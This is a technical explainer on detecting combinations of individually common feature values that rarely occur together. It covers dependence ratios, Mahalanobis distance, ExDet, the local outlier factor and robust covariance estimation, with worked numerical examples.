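# Detecting unfamiliar combinations of feature values with novelty detectors and clustering

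## How can feature values that are ordinary one by one be unfamiliar together?

An unfamiliar combination is a set of feature values that are each common in a dataset but rarely or never occur together. *A Typology of Data Anomalies* (Foorthuis, 2021) gives the example of a dog recorded as male, puppy and pregnant. Any large register of dogs includes many males, many puppies and a fair number of pregnant dogs, so checking each value separately would not reveal the error, even though a male puppy cannot be pregnant.

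Unfamiliar combinations matter in machine learning because training constrains a model only on inputs like those in its training data. The model still returns an answer for other inputs, and the answer may give no sign that it is an extrapolation. Novelty detectors and clustering methods compare a new input with the training data before anyone relies on the answer.

A feature is one measured or computed property of an input, such as a patient's age, an object's colour, or one coordinate of the list of numbers a neural network uses to represent an image. The marginal distribution of a feature is how often each of its values occurs, ignoring the other features. The joint distribution is how often values of several features occur together. Suppose a register holds 10,000 dogs, of which half are male and 3 percent are pregnant. If sex and pregnancy were unrelated, we would expect 150 pregnant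 males. The joint distribution shows that there are none, which can't be worked out from the two marginal distributions.

Foorthuis sorts anomalies by the type of data involved and by whether one feature is enough to reveal them, which yields six types. A fuller review by the same author, *On the Nature and Types of Anomalies* (2020), adds anomalies that consist of whole groups of cases and arrives at nine types and 63 subtypes. For single inputs the scheme stays as it was:

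| | Numbers | Categories | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature reveals it | Type I: a person 246 cm tall | Type II: a class that hardly ever occurs | Type III: an extreme number and a rare class in one record |
| Only the combination reveals it | Type IV: a person of 182 cm and 53 kg | Type V: the pregnant male puppy | Type VI: a common class among numbers where it hardly ever occurs |

The types in the lower row are all unfamiliar combinations. Type VI is perhaps the least obvious. Foorthuis illustrates it with a Dutch register of income data, where some transactions had a common code but wages and social charges that nearly always went with a different code. Several of these were real errors, which the register's staff then fixed by improving the software. A Type IV case can lie well inside the edge of the data. If the familiar points form a ring, a point in the empty middle is as unusual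 as one outside the ring.

Authors differ on where the boundary between the two rows lies. Costa and Papatsouma (2023), in *Outlier detection for mixed-type data*, distinguish "marginal" from "joint" outliers, but they call a row marginal if it is outlying within the categorical features taken together or within the numerical features taken together, so the pregnant male puppy is a marginal outlier by their definition.

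### Scores, thresholds and measures

An input is out of distribution (OOD) when it is unlikely to have come from the distribution that produced the training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) divides these cases into semantic shift, where the input belongs to a class missing from the training data, and covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but the inputs look different. Most OOD detection research focuses on new classes. An unfamiliar combination needs no new class or new feature value, so a detector's success at spotting photographs of unknown animals, for example, is only indirect evidence that it will spot a familiar animal with an unfamiliar mixture of traits.

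A novelty detector learns from a reference set, usually the training data or part of it, and scores each new input by how much it differs from that set. The score may be a distance, such as the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the mean of the data, adjusted for the data's spread and correlations. The user picks a threshold, and the detector flags every input that scores above it.

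scikit-learn's *Novelty and Outlier Detection*, the guide to a widely used Python library, separates two tasks that are easy to confuse. In novelty detection the reference data are clean and the question concerns a new observation. In outlier detection the anomalies already sit among the data, and the method has to find them there. The guide adds that the available outlier detectors cannot handle anomalies that form a dense cluster, because these methods assume that anomalies lie in sparse regions. Novelty detection can handle them, provided the region was sparse in the reference set. Imagine that a faulty import adds four hundred pregnant males to the register of dogs. An outlier detector run on the whole register may well take them for a normal group. A novelty detector that learned from the register as it stood before the import has a chance of flagging every one, while a detector that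 learned from it afterwards has lost most of its reason to flag the next one. (Yang and colleagues use "novelty detection" more narrowly, for inputs that belong to none of the training categories. The wider sense is the useful one here.)

A detector's false positive rate is the share of familiar inputs it flags at a given threshold, and its recall is the share of unfamiliar inputs it flags. The share of flags that are correct depends on both rates and on how common unfamiliar inputs are. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, a detector with a false positive rate of 5 percent and a recall of 80 percent flags 80 unfamiliar inputs and 495 familiar ones, so about one flag in seven is correct.

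To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers mostly use the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) interprets it as the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has 1. The AUROC doesn't depend on how rare the anomalies are, so the detector with one correct flag in seven could still have a fairly good AUROC. Papers also differ in which inputs they count as positives. *Outlier Exposure* counts the OOD inputs, whereas Yang and colleagues describe evaluations that count the normal inputs, so that a "false positive" is an anomaly the detector accepted as normal.

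### What range checks let through

A range check stores the smallest and largest training value of each feature and accepts any input whose values all lie between them. It takes little computation, is easy to explain, and catches a height of 246 cm if everyone in the training data is shorter. Ecologists use models to predict where a species can live from conditions such as temperature and rainfall. In *Here be dragons*, Mesgaran, Cousens and Webber (2014) found that most methods for detecting extrapolation in that field checked the range of each variable individually, although a model can also extrapolate on inputs well inside all of those ranges.

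Suppose two features x and y both run from 0 to 1, and the training points evenly fill the band where x and y differ by less than 0.1. Range checks on each feature accept the whole unit square. The area outside the band consists of two right triangles with short sides of 0.9, which have a combined area of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The band therefore covers only 19 percent of what the checks accept.

No value of x or y is rare in this example. The density of each is constant between 0.1 and 0.9 and falls to half that level at the ends of the range. The point (0.2, 0.8) therefore combines two ordinary values, but the nearest training data are about 0.35 away, a third of the width of the square.

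The problem grows quickly with more features. With ten such pairs, independent of one another, the data occupy only 0.19^10, or about 6 parts in 100 million, of the box that twenty range checks accept. This figure shows how little the range checks rule out. It doesn't estimate how often a deployed model receives an unfamiliar combination, because real inputs are not spread evenly across the box.

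The training data don't determine how a model behaves in the empty part of the box. Suppose one model returns the value of x and another returns the value of y. On the band their answers differ by less than 0.1, and with slightly noisy training labels nobody could tell which is better. At (0.2, 0.8), however, the first returns 0.2 and the second returns 0.8. *AnyGoal* (2026) makes the general point for world models, which predict how an environment will respond to an action. The environment's rules are the same in training and testing, but an agent with a new goal produces pairs of situation and action that never occurred in training, even though the situation and the action are each familiar. Models that are accurate on the training distribution and agree on all the training data may still make different predictions for these pairs.

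### Why an unfamiliar combination requires dependence

Two features are independent when knowing the value of one gives no information about the other. Their joint density is then the product of the marginal densities:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y)

If x and y are independent and both values are common, neither factor on the right is small, so the pair turns up about as often as the two separate frequencies would lead us to expect, and it isn't surprising. For example, if one person in seven was born on a Tuesday and one in ten wears a certain shoe size, then one person in seventy has both. The distribution can have a hole or a thin patch that doesn't show up in any single feature only if the features depend on each other, as x and y do in the band and as sex and pregnancy do in dogs.

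Keller, Müller and Böhm (2012), in *HiCS*, turned this into a definition. They take an object described by d features and compute the density it would have if the features were independent, which is the product of the d marginal densities. The object is a "non-trivial outlier" if its actual joint density is far below that product:

p(x₁, …, x_d) ≪ p(x₁) · p(x₂) · … · p(x_d)

This directly implies their first theorem, that no non-trivial outlier exists when the features are independent. In that case the two sides are equal by definition, so the left side can never be far below the right. They illustrate the theorem with two scatter plots that share the same marginal distributions. In the uncorrelated plot, the only outlier already stands out on one of the axes. The correlated plot contains that outlier and a second one, whose value on each axis is ordinary.

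The definition gives no number for "far below." The inequality also does not require each value to be common. The paper adds that requirement in words, saying that all of a non-trivial outlier's single values lie in regions of high density. Both conditions are needed here, because an object with one very rare value could also satisfy the inequality. Dependence between features is necessary for such an outlier but not sufficient. A group of strongly dependent features may contain no outlier at all, which the paper accepts as a limitation of its method of searching for such groups.

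Features can also depend on one another even when every pair of them looks independent. Keller and colleagues illustrate this with four equally dense clusters in a cube, placed so that every pair of features looks evenly spread. The same can happen with categories. If three features are each high or low, and the data contain only the four combinations with no highs or two highs, all equally common, then any two features show all four pairings equally often, as independence predicts. Yet a case with one high or three highs never occurs. Keller and colleagues consider such an arrangement extremely contrived and expect that dependence among many features will usually also show up to some degree among fewer of them. That expectation is reasonable for measured data, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

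The simpler cases also occur outside diagrams. *Localized Anomaly Detection via Differentiable D-vine Copulas* (2026) studies sensor data in which ordinary and anomalous readings overlap almost perfectly in plots of the variables. One sensor has stopped following the network's shared behaviour, but its readings remain in the normal range, so the anomaly lies in how the sensors' readings depend on each other.

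### The dependence ratio

Dividing the joint density by the product of the marginals gives a number that isolates the part of an input's strangeness due to the combination:

r(x, y) = p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y))

A ratio of 1 means the pair occurs as often as independence predicts. A ratio well above 1 means the values tend to occur together. A ratio near 0 for two common values marks an unfamiliar combination. In the band example, r is 0 everywhere outside the band, 4.75 along most of the diagonal, and 19 at the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), where each value is a little less common and narrows down the other more. For more than two features, the denominator is the product of all the marginals.

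This quantity is called the copula density. Sklar's theorem (1959) states that any joint density with continuous marginals is the product of those marginals and a unique factor that captures all the dependence between the features. *Your copula is a classifier in disguise* (Huk, Steel and Dutta, 2024) writes that factor as the ratio above and shows how to estimate it by training a classifier to distinguish real data points from an equal number of artificial points, whose features are drawn independently from the same marginals. If the best possible classifier gives a point probability h of being real, then h / (1 − h) equals r. When h is below 1/2, the point's values occur together less often than they would if the features were independent.

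Taking logarithms shows what a plain density score mixes up:

−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y) − log r(x, y)

The left side measures how surprising the input is as a whole. The first two terms on the right measure how surprising each value is on its own, and the last measures how surprising it is to see them together. Any of the three can make the joint density low. The ratio leaves out the first two terms, so it doesn't detect a rare value when the rest of the input is ordinary, and a range check is still useful alongside it.

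Another advantage of the ratio over density is that it doesn't depend on the units of measurement. If we replace x with u = g(x), where g is any smooth increasing function, the density of u is p(x) divided by the slope of g at x, because stretching an axis spreads out the points on it. The joint density is divided by the same slope, so the slope cancels in the ratio.

In the band, the points (0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.9) both have a joint density of about 5.3. If we record x² instead of x, the density at each point is divided by the slope of x², which is 0.2 at the first point and 1.8 at the second. The densities become about 26 and 2.9, so two points that were equally familiar by this measure now differ by a factor of nine, although the change adds no information. The ratio of the joint density to the product of the marginal densities is 4.75 at both points, whether we record x or x².

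Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, based a general objection to density scoring on this. They argue that an invertible change of description preserves all the information about an input, so with unlimited data it should not change whether the input counts as anomalous. Density scoring fails this requirement even when the density is estimated perfectly. Under mild conditions, such a change can make the density of any continuous distribution the same everywhere, which leaves no low-density region to flag.

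The dependence ratio avoids the objection only when each feature is changed separately. The transformation that Le Lan and Dinh use computes each new feature from several old ones and makes the new features independent, so the ratio becomes 1 everywhere and the unfamiliar combinations disappear along with the low densities. Combining features can have a similar effect in everyday data. The person who is 182 cm tall and weighs 53 kg has two ordinary measurements but an odd combination. Dividing the weight in kilograms by the square of the height in metres gives a body mass index of 16, a single number that a range check would catch.

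Costa and Papatsouma describe a hospital that chooses a treatment according to body mass index but records only height, weight and treatment. An analyst who knows this rule can find a patient on the wrong treatment with a quick calculation, but is unlikely to notice one otherwise. So whether something is an unfamiliar combination or an extreme value depends on which features are listed. If domain experts can name the quantity that matters, adding it as a feature may help more than using a more sophisticated detector.

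Several fields have their own names for this phenomenon. Ecologists call it combinatorial extrapolation. The function documented in densitymodelling's *compute extrapolation* follows Mesgaran and colleagues. It returns a negative number when a variable is outside its range, a number between 0 and 1 for familiar conditions, and a number above 1 for a new combination within the ranges. Machine-learning researchers use the terms compositional shift and compositional OOD inputs, and call it compositional generalisation when a model handles such inputs well. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) describes compositional generalisation as generalising to "unknown combinations of *known* concepts" and notes that the field had no standard way of measuring it.

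Researchers who test detectors usually call these cases dependency anomalies, or dependency outliers, and generate them artificially. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Outlier Detection with Realistic Synthetic Data* (2020) fits the distribution of each feature and a model of the dependence between them, then draws new points with the dependence removed, so that the points keep each feature's distribution but none of the relations between features. *ADBench* (2022), a large comparison of detectors, uses the same method. *MacrOData* (2026) instead breaks the relations by inverting some features, so that high values replace low ones, or by permuting their values.

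The first recipe produces some points that are familiar. In the band example, about a fifth of the points with independently drawn x and y land inside the band by chance, where they are virtually indistinguishable from real data. Even an ideal detector would therefore reach an AUROC of only about 0.9 on that test. Flipping y moves the points to the opposite diagonal, and only a tenth of them land where the two bands cross. A middling score on dependency anomalies can therefore be partly due to the test, especially where the original dependence was weak.

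### Rare, unseen and excluded combinations

So far the distributions have been known exactly, but in practice we have only a finite reference set. A combination can be missing from that set for different reasons, and what we should conclude depends on the reason. *A Deep Generative Model for Feasible and Diverse Population Synthesis* (Kim and Bansal, 2022) provides an example. It pooled travel surveys covering more than a million South Koreans, described by 13 categorical attributes such as age band, type of home and way of commuting. It then treated the pooled data as a population and drew a 5 percent sample, so we can check what the sample leaves out, which is rarely possible.

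A combination can be rare because one of its values is rare. People aged 85 to 90 make up 0.42 percent of this population, and 0.82 percent of people live in a dual-purpose house. If the two attributes were independent, about 37 of the million people would have both, and a 5 percent sample would contain about two of them. If the sample contains none, the rarity of the two values is enough to explain the absence. A check on single features already gives some warning of such an input.

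In other cases the values are common, but the sample is too small to include all their combinations. In *Generating Feasible and Diverse Synthetic Populations Using Diffusion Models*, Tang, Lu and Feng (2025) counted 264,005 distinct combinations of the 13 attributes in the population and 30,820 in a sample of 53,506 people. The sample held 11.67 percent of the combinations, which covered 56.35 percent of the population. The other 44 percent of people have combinations that the sample lacks, and there is nothing odd about them. Researchers who generate synthetic populations call these missing combinations sampling zeros. A detector that used this sample as its reference set and flagged every combination absent from it would have a false positive rate above 40 percent.

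Finally, a combination can be missing because its values exclude each other. Such a gap is usually called a structural zero. *Using saturated count models for user-friendly synthesis of categorical data* (2021) gives the example of a three-year-old at secondary school, and a pregnant male puppy is another. However, *Prediction of rare feature combinations in population synthesis* (2019) points out that many supposedly impossible combinations are only very unlikely, and that the modeller has ruled them out for convenience.

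A combination may also be missing because of how the data were collected, even though it occurs in the world. *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025) considers a set of training images that shows every combination of gender and hair colour except blond women. A detector cannot distinguish this gap from a structural zero, but the difference matters to the person who reads the flag, because a pregnant male dog is almost certainly an error in the record, whereas a blond woman is a valid input that the model has not been trained on.

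For two features, the expected count distinguishes an excluded combination from one that is missing by chance. It is the size of the reference set multiplied by the two values' marginal shares. The expected count for very old residents of dual-purpose houses was about two, and if the attributes are independent, a sample will miss such a pair about one time in six. Children aged 10 to 14 make up 7.59 percent of the Korean population and holders of a driving licence make up 60.13 percent, so independence would put about 2,440 children with licences in the sample. If the sample contains none, chance does not explain their absence.

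The calculation fails when it covers many features at once. The survey's 13 attributes allow about 197 million combinations, so its sample of 53,506 people averages fewer than 0.0003 people per combination, and the absence of a complete combination is almost no evidence of anything. *Compositional World Knowledge* discusses a collection of images with 40 yes-or-no attributes, which would need over a trillion examples to show every combination once. A detector therefore can't treat only the combinations in its reference set as familiar, and has to assess each input by comparing it with the training examples close to it.

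## How do distance-based detectors score an unfamiliar combination?

A distance-based detector scores an input by how far it lies from the reference data. Straight-line distance from the mean is a poor score for unfamiliar combinations because it ignores how the features are related. Suppose two features each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) both lie 2.1 from the mean, but only the first fits the correlation. A detector can instead correct the distance for correlation or measure it from the nearest reference points.

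### The Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance makes the correction with the covariance matrix Σ, a table that holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. For an input x and a reference mean μ, the squared distance is

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

As De Maesschalck (2000) explains, the distance takes account of correlation because the formula contains the inverse of this matrix. For two standardised features x and y with correlation ρ, it reduces to

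D² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

At (1.5, 1.5) the numerator is 2.25 − 4.05 + 2.25 = 0.45, and dividing by 0.19 gives a squared distance of 2.4. At (1.5, −1.5) the middle term changes sign, so the numerator is 8.55 and the squared distance is 45. The data have a variance of 1.9 along the rising diagonal and only 0.1 along the falling one, so a step of the same length produces 19 times the squared distance along the falling diagonal.

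Knowing how the scores of familiar inputs are distributed helps in choosing a cutoff. Etherington (2021), in *Mahalanobis distances for ecological niche modelling and outlier detection*, notes that for normally distributed data D² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are features. With two features, 99 percent of familiar inputs score below 9.2. A detector with this cutoff accepts (1.5, 1.5) and flags (1.5, −1.5) by a wide margin. About 13 percent of values in a normal distribution lie at least 1.5 standard deviations from the mean, so a sensible check on single features would flag neither point.

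Some authors use "Mahalanobis distance" for D² and others for its square root. Etherington uses it for D², and R Documentation's *Mahalanobis Distance* states that the function of that name in the statistical language R returns the squared distance. Comparing D² with a threshold meant for its square root, such as the square root of 9.2 (about 3), flags 22 percent of familiar inputs instead of 1 percent.

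The score also depends on how strong the relation is. If the correlation were 0.5, the point (1.5, −1.5) would have a squared distance of 9.0 and would just pass. With no correlation it would score 4.5, the same as (1.5, 1.5).

A large Mahalanobis distance doesn't always mean an unfamiliar combination, because two large values that go together can also produce one. For normal data, the dependence ratio r from the previous section separates the two cases. It equals exp((x² + y² − D²)/2) / √(1 − ρ²), which gives the following values at a correlation of 0.9:

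| Point | D² | Above 9.2? | Dependence ratio r |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 2.4 | no | 6.7 |
| (1.5, −1.5) | 45 | yes | 0.000000004 |
| (0.7, −0.7) | 9.8 | yes | 0.03 |
| (3, 3) | 9.5 | yes | about 160 |

The last two points have almost the same score for opposite reasons. At (0.7, −0.7), both values are common but the combination is unusual. At (3, 3), each value is rare, but anyone who knew one of them would expect the other to be large too.

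### ExDet: ranges first, then combinations

ExDet, short for extrapolation detection, is the tool that Mesgaran and colleagues built for ecological models. It checks ranges and combinations in separate steps.

The first step computes a score called NT1. A feature contributes 0 if its value lies within the reference range. Otherwise it contributes minus the distance to the nearer end of the range, divided by the width of the range. If the reference temperatures run from 10 to 20 °C, a temperature of 23 °C contributes −0.3. NT1 is the sum over all features, so a second feature that contributes −0.1 brings it to −0.4. An older measure called MESS instead keeps only the most negative contribution, according to the manual for *r.exdet*, a version of the tool in the GRASS mapping software.

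If NT1 is 0, every value is within its range, and ExDet goes on to compute NT2:

NT2(x) = D²(x) / (largest D² among the reference points)

A value above 1 means that the input lies farther from the mean, after allowing for correlation, than any reference point does. In ExDet, this is a novel combination. The R code that Bouchet published as *EXtrapolation DETection tool* computes both distances with R's built-in function, which returns them squared, so NT2 is a ratio of squared distances. Taking square roots would not change which inputs exceed 1, but an input with an NT2 of 1.44 is 20 percent farther from the mean than the farthest reference point, not 44 percent.

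The guide to dsmextra, an R package that includes this code, applies ExDet to a survey of sperm whales off the US East Coast. The reference set is 949 stretches of sea that the survey ships covered, and the target is a map of 5,285 cells for which a model would predict whale density. Five features describe each place: seabed depth, surface temperature, biological productivity, distance to the nearest canyon or seamount, and the energy of swirling currents. ExDet identifies 65 cells that fall outside the range of at least one feature and another 45 with novel combinations. Range checks alone would have missed those 45, about two-fifths of the 110 cells that ExDet classifies as extrapolation.

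ExDet identifies the feature responsible for a novel combination by leaving out each feature in turn, recomputing the distance using the remaining features, and picking the feature whose removal reduces the distance most. Suppose three features all have correlations of 0.9 with one another, and an input has the values (1.5, 1.5, −1.5). Its squared distance is 60. Leaving out the first or second feature still leaves a mismatched pair with a squared distance of 45, whereas leaving out the third reduces it to 2.4, so ExDet picks the third. With only two features, the method can't single out either one, because only the pair is unusual and removing either value from (1.5, −1.5) leaves a single ordinary value.

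For the whale survey, the package labels 39 of the 45 cells "productivity" and the other six "depth". The "depth" label is doubtful. The version of Bouchet's code documented in February 2022 leaves out each feature in turn, starting with the last, but appears to name the results starting with the first. Productivity is the third of five features, so its label is right either way. In the six cells labelled "depth", the feature responsible may be the currents.

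### One extreme reference point can hide the rest

One weakness of NT2 is that its denominator depends on a single reference point. In the earlier example of two features with a correlation of 0.9, the largest squared distance among 1,000 normally distributed reference points will be around 14, so (1.5, −1.5) gets an NT2 of about 3. If we add one faulty record at (3, −3) to the reference points, the NT2 of (1.5, −1.5) drops to 0.25, because the faulty record lies twice as far out in the same direction and its squared distance is four times as large.

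An extreme point has this effect even if it follows the correlation. For example, a single reference point at (7, 7) raises the largest squared distance to about 49, which is enough to lower the NT2 of (1.5, −1.5) to 0.92. One distant point in any direction enlarges the region that the detector accepts in every direction.

Something similar seems to happen in the whale survey. ExDet finds 213 novel combinations when it uses only depth, temperature and productivity, but 45 when it uses all five features. According to the figures in the dsmextra guide, at most 26 of the 213 cells could have fallen outside the range of one of the added features. Adding features can't reduce a cell's squared distance, so at least 142 cells changed from novel to familiar because the largest distance in the reference data rose by a greater factor than their own.

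The maximum also grows with the size of the reference set, even if all the data are sound. For two normally distributed features, it is typically about 10 with 100 reference points and 28 with a million. The point (1, −1) has a squared distance of 20, so it counts as novel with 100 reference points but familiar with a million.

A quantile of the reference distances is a more stable cutoff than their maximum. In *Identifying and characterizing extrapolation in multivariate response data*, Bartley, Hanks and colleagues (2019) note that such cutoffs can work reasonably well without any assumption about the distribution. With the 99th percentile, one bad point among 1,000 makes almost no difference, but the detector flags about 1 percent of familiar inputs. Bartley and colleagues also show that comparing with the maximum predates ExDet. The statistician Cook had already treated a linear regression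 prediction as an extrapolation when the point's leverage exceeded the largest in the training data. Leverage measures how strongly a point's observed outcome affects the model's prediction for it, and it increases with D².

### Distance to the nearest neighbours

Two inputs can have the same NT2 even if one has hundreds of reference points nearby and the other has hardly any. The dsmextra guide therefore recommends also checking the share of reference data near an input. Nearest-neighbour detectors use this kind of information directly, without needing a mean or a covariance matrix.

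The simplest version finds the k reference points closest to the input and takes the distance to the farthest of them as the score:

dₖ(x) = distance from x to its k-th nearest reference point

In the band from the previous section, x and y both run from 0 to 1 and always differ by less than 0.1. If 1,000 reference points are spread evenly over the band, a point in its interior is about 0.025 from its tenth-nearest neighbour. A point on one of the long edges, where half of the surroundings are empty, is about 0.035 from its tenth-nearest neighbour. The unfamiliar combination (0.2, 0.8) is about 0.37 from its tenth-nearest neighbour, roughly fifteen times the distance for an interior point.

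This score has no universal threshold, because typical distances depend on the units, the number of features and the size of the reference set. A user can hold back some familiar inputs, compute their distances to the remaining reference points, and set the threshold at, say, the 99th percentile of these distances. The held-back inputs must not be part of the reference set, or each would match itself at distance zero.

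A single threshold on distance works well if the reference data are about equally dense everywhere. *LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) gives an example where it can't work. The dataset has a loose group of 400 points, a tight group of 100, and an odd point just outside the tight group. That point is closer to the tight group than the members of the loose group are to one another, so any threshold low enough to flag it would also flag the whole loose group.

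### The local outlier factor

Breunig and colleagues' solution, the local outlier factor (LOF), uses three steps to compare the density of points around an input with the density around its neighbours.

First, it computes a "reachability distance" from the input p to each of its k nearest neighbours o. This is the ordinary distance, except that it can't be smaller than the distance from o to o's own k-th neighbour:

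reach(p, o) = max(dₖ(o), d(p, o))

The lower limit smooths out chance differences between points that are all very close to o. Next, it turns the average of these distances into a local density:

density(p) = 1 / (average of reach(p, o) over the k neighbours)

Finally, it divides the density of each neighbour by the density of p and takes the average:

LOF(p) = average of density(o) / density(p) over the same neighbours

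Suppose reachability distances are about 0.1 inside the tight group and about 1 inside the loose one, and a new input lies 0.5 from its neighbours in the tight group. Its density is 1/0.5 = 2 and theirs is 1/0.1 = 10, so its LOF is 10/2 = 5. A member of the loose group has the same density as its neighbours, 1, so its LOF is 1. Breunig and colleagues prove that points deep inside a group of even density have an LOF close to 1, however loose the group is.

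Local density matters for unfamiliar combinations when features are more tightly related in some parts of the data than in others. Suppose children of the same height differ in weight by only a few kilograms, while adults of the same height differ by tens of kilograms. Being 10 kg heavier than is typical for one's height is then unusual for a child but not for an adult. LOF can adapt to this difference, whereas a global distance threshold would either miss such a child or flag many of the adults.

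However, the same property can be a drawback when the aim is to check whether a model has enough training data near an input. An input in a sparse region may have an LOF of 1 because its neighbours are isolated too. Its plain neighbour distance would be large, which is a more useful warning in this case.

LOF scores are also hard to compare between datasets. In one of Breunig and colleagues' tests on ice hockey statistics, the highest score was 2.4, while some local outliers reached 7 in a collection of television snapshots described by 64 colour features. Duplicates can also make densities infinite, because if more than k reference rows are identical, the average reachability distance of each is zero. This can easily happen in tables with rounded values. Breunig and colleagues suggest counting only neighbours at distinct positions to avoid it. *A New Local Distance-Based Outlier Detection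 Approach for Scattered Real-World Data* (2009) reports that both LOF and plain neighbour distance have low precision when the data are scattered, and proposes another relative distance instead.

### Scaling and the choice of k

Changing a feature's units changes the distances between neighbours but not the Mahalanobis distance, since the covariance matrix changes along with the data. If a table records height in metres and weight in kilograms, a height difference of 20 cm counts for less than a weight difference of 1 kg, so a detector based on neighbour distances in effect checks only weight. The nearest neighbours of the person who is 182 cm tall and weighs 53 kg are then other people who weigh about 53 kg, most of them much shorter, and the person's score is hardly higher than anyone else's.

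The usual remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation or its range before measuring distances. The dsmextra package uses Gower's distance, which divides the difference between two points on each feature by that feature's range, then averages the results. One mistaken height of 1,820 cm could make the range of heights more than twenty times as wide, and height would then contribute almost nothing to the distance. In a large dataset, a single error affects the standard deviation less than the range.

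Scaling features equally doesn't remove the correlation between them, so an input can badly break a tight relation and still lie only a short straight-line distance from the data. A detector can use the Mahalanobis distance, measured from the input to each reference point rather than to the mean. When two features have a correlation of 0.9, this stretches the narrow direction of the data by a factor of 4.4 compared with the wide one, so departures from the relation add more to the distance. With either distance, every feature in the table counts, relevant or not, so the few that matter have less influence as the number of features grows.

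The value of k determines how many similar reference cases a combination needs to count as familiar. With k = 1, a single puppy wrongly recorded in the register as a pregnant male would be enough for a detector to accept the next one. With k = 20, the combination would have to occur about twenty times. But if a legitimate group has only twelve members, some of a new member's 20 nearest neighbours will lie outside the group, and the detector may flag every new member.

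Breunig and colleagues use three groups of 10, 35 and 500 points to show how much LOF scores can depend on k, the number of neighbours. The smallest group stands out strongly when k is between 10 and 35. The points in the middle group start to look like outliers at k = 45, when their neighbourhoods begin to include members of the largest group. The largest group's scores stay near 1 throughout. Even for a single normal distribution, LOF doesn't rise or fall steadily with k.

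"LOF: Identifying Density-Based Local Outliers" recommends computing LOF for a range of k and keeping the highest score for each point. The lower end of the range should be at least 10, because smaller values gave some points in uniformly distributed data an LOF well above 1, and 10 to 20 worked well on most of the paper's datasets. The upper end should be the size of the largest group whose members the user would still want to flag. The user has to choose that size from knowledge of the subject, because no formula can determine it.

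### Too few reference points

The Mahalanobis distance needs a good estimate of the covariance matrix, which is hard to obtain when there are many features. For 50 features the matrix has 1,275 separate entries. With 50 or fewer reference points, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so the distance can't be computed. With somewhat more points, the distance can be computed but is misleading, because the reference points by chance vary very little in some directions, which makes new inputs seem to lie far out.

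With 50 normally distributed features and 100 reference points, a new familiar input has an average D² of 104. If the true mean and covariance were known, the average would be 50 and the 99 percent cutoff would be 76. Applying that cutoff here would flag roughly four in five familiar inputs. NT2 does no better, because each reference point helps determine the matrix used to compute its own D², and none of the 100 can have a D² above 98. With 1,000 reference points, the average for new familiar inputs falls to 53, which mostly removes the problem.

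Using fewer features or collecting more reference data can improve the estimate of the matrix. Setting the threshold from held-out familiar inputs restores the intended false positive rate but doesn't improve that estimate, so the detector may still miss many unfamiliar combinations.

### Errors in the reference data

Faulty reference points distort the mean and covariance and can make similar faults look normal, which statisticians call masking. Suppose that 10 percent of the reference set is faulty records at (1.5, −1.5), while the rest has a correlation of 0.9. The faults widen the data along the falling diagonal so much that the squared distance of (1.5, −1.5) drops from 45 to 7.4, below the cutoff. A nearest-neighbour detector would do even worse, because in a reference set of 1,000 it would find 100 identical records at distance zero.

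Robust estimators are designed to compute the mean and covariance from the part of the data that isn't contaminated by outliers. The best known is the minimum covariance determinant (MCD), which uses the h points, out of n, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. These are roughly the h points that fit into the smallest ellipsoid. Trying every subset would take far too long. *A Stability Framework for Parameter Selection in the Minimum Covariance Determinant Problem* (2024) describes the first efficient algorithm, FastMCD, which Rousseeuw and Driessen published in 1999. FastMCD starts from a random subset, computes its mean and covariance, and uses them to calculate the Mahalanobis distance of all n points. It keeps the h closest points as the new subset and repeats until the subset stops changing.

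*Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (2017) compares ordinary Mahalanobis distances with robust distances, using two measurements on a set of wines. Three wines look like mild outliers by the ordinary distances, while eight are clearly outliers by the robust ones.

The user has to choose h. If 10 percent of the reference points are faulty and h is 95 percent of the data, at least half of the faulty points must remain in the subset. Setting h to just over half of the data allows the method to exclude all the faulty points, but it also discards many sound points and may exclude a legitimate minority.

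Etherington tested this trade-off in simulations of an imaginary dragon species whose preferred combinations of temperature and rainfall he had defined. He drew samples of sightings, estimated the preferred conditions with Mahalanobis distances, and correlated the estimates with the true preferences, repeating each setting 500 times. He compared the ordinary mean and covariance with MCD and a similar method, the minimum volume ellipsoid, keeping 55, 75 or 95 percent of the points.

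With accurate data, the ordinary estimates did better in samples of fewer than about 50 sightings. When he replaced some sightings with random places in New Zealand to represent errors, the robust methods did better. He also tried samples in which every sighting was genuine, but many came from the climates that are most common in New Zealand. When more than about half of the sightings had this bias, the robust methods that kept only 55 percent of the points did worse than the ordinary estimates, because they estimated the whole range from the over-represented climates. The methods that kept 95 percent did not have this problem and still improved on the ordinary estimates when errors made up less than about 20 percent of the sample.

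Etherington concludes that no method is best in every case, and he criticises studies that don't report how much of the data they kept. His simulations used only two features and measured how well each method recovered the species' preferences, not how many unfamiliar combinations it detected. The conflict they reveal still applies to novelty detection. When a small set of reference points is unusual, a robust estimator can't distinguish mistakes from valid cases that the data under-represent.

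### Curves and separate groups

The Mahalanobis distance describes the data with a single ellipse, which doesn't fit some relations between features. Suppose x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and y is x² plus a little noise. Then y depends almost entirely on x, but their correlation is 0 because y falls as x rises to 0, then rises with x. The mean of the data is (0, 1/3). Both values are common, but the combination is unfamiliar because y should be near 0 when x is 0. The nearest data are about a third of a unit away. Yet the squared Mahalanobis distance of this point is 0, the most familiar score possible, while (1, 1), a genuine point at the end of the curve, scores about 8.

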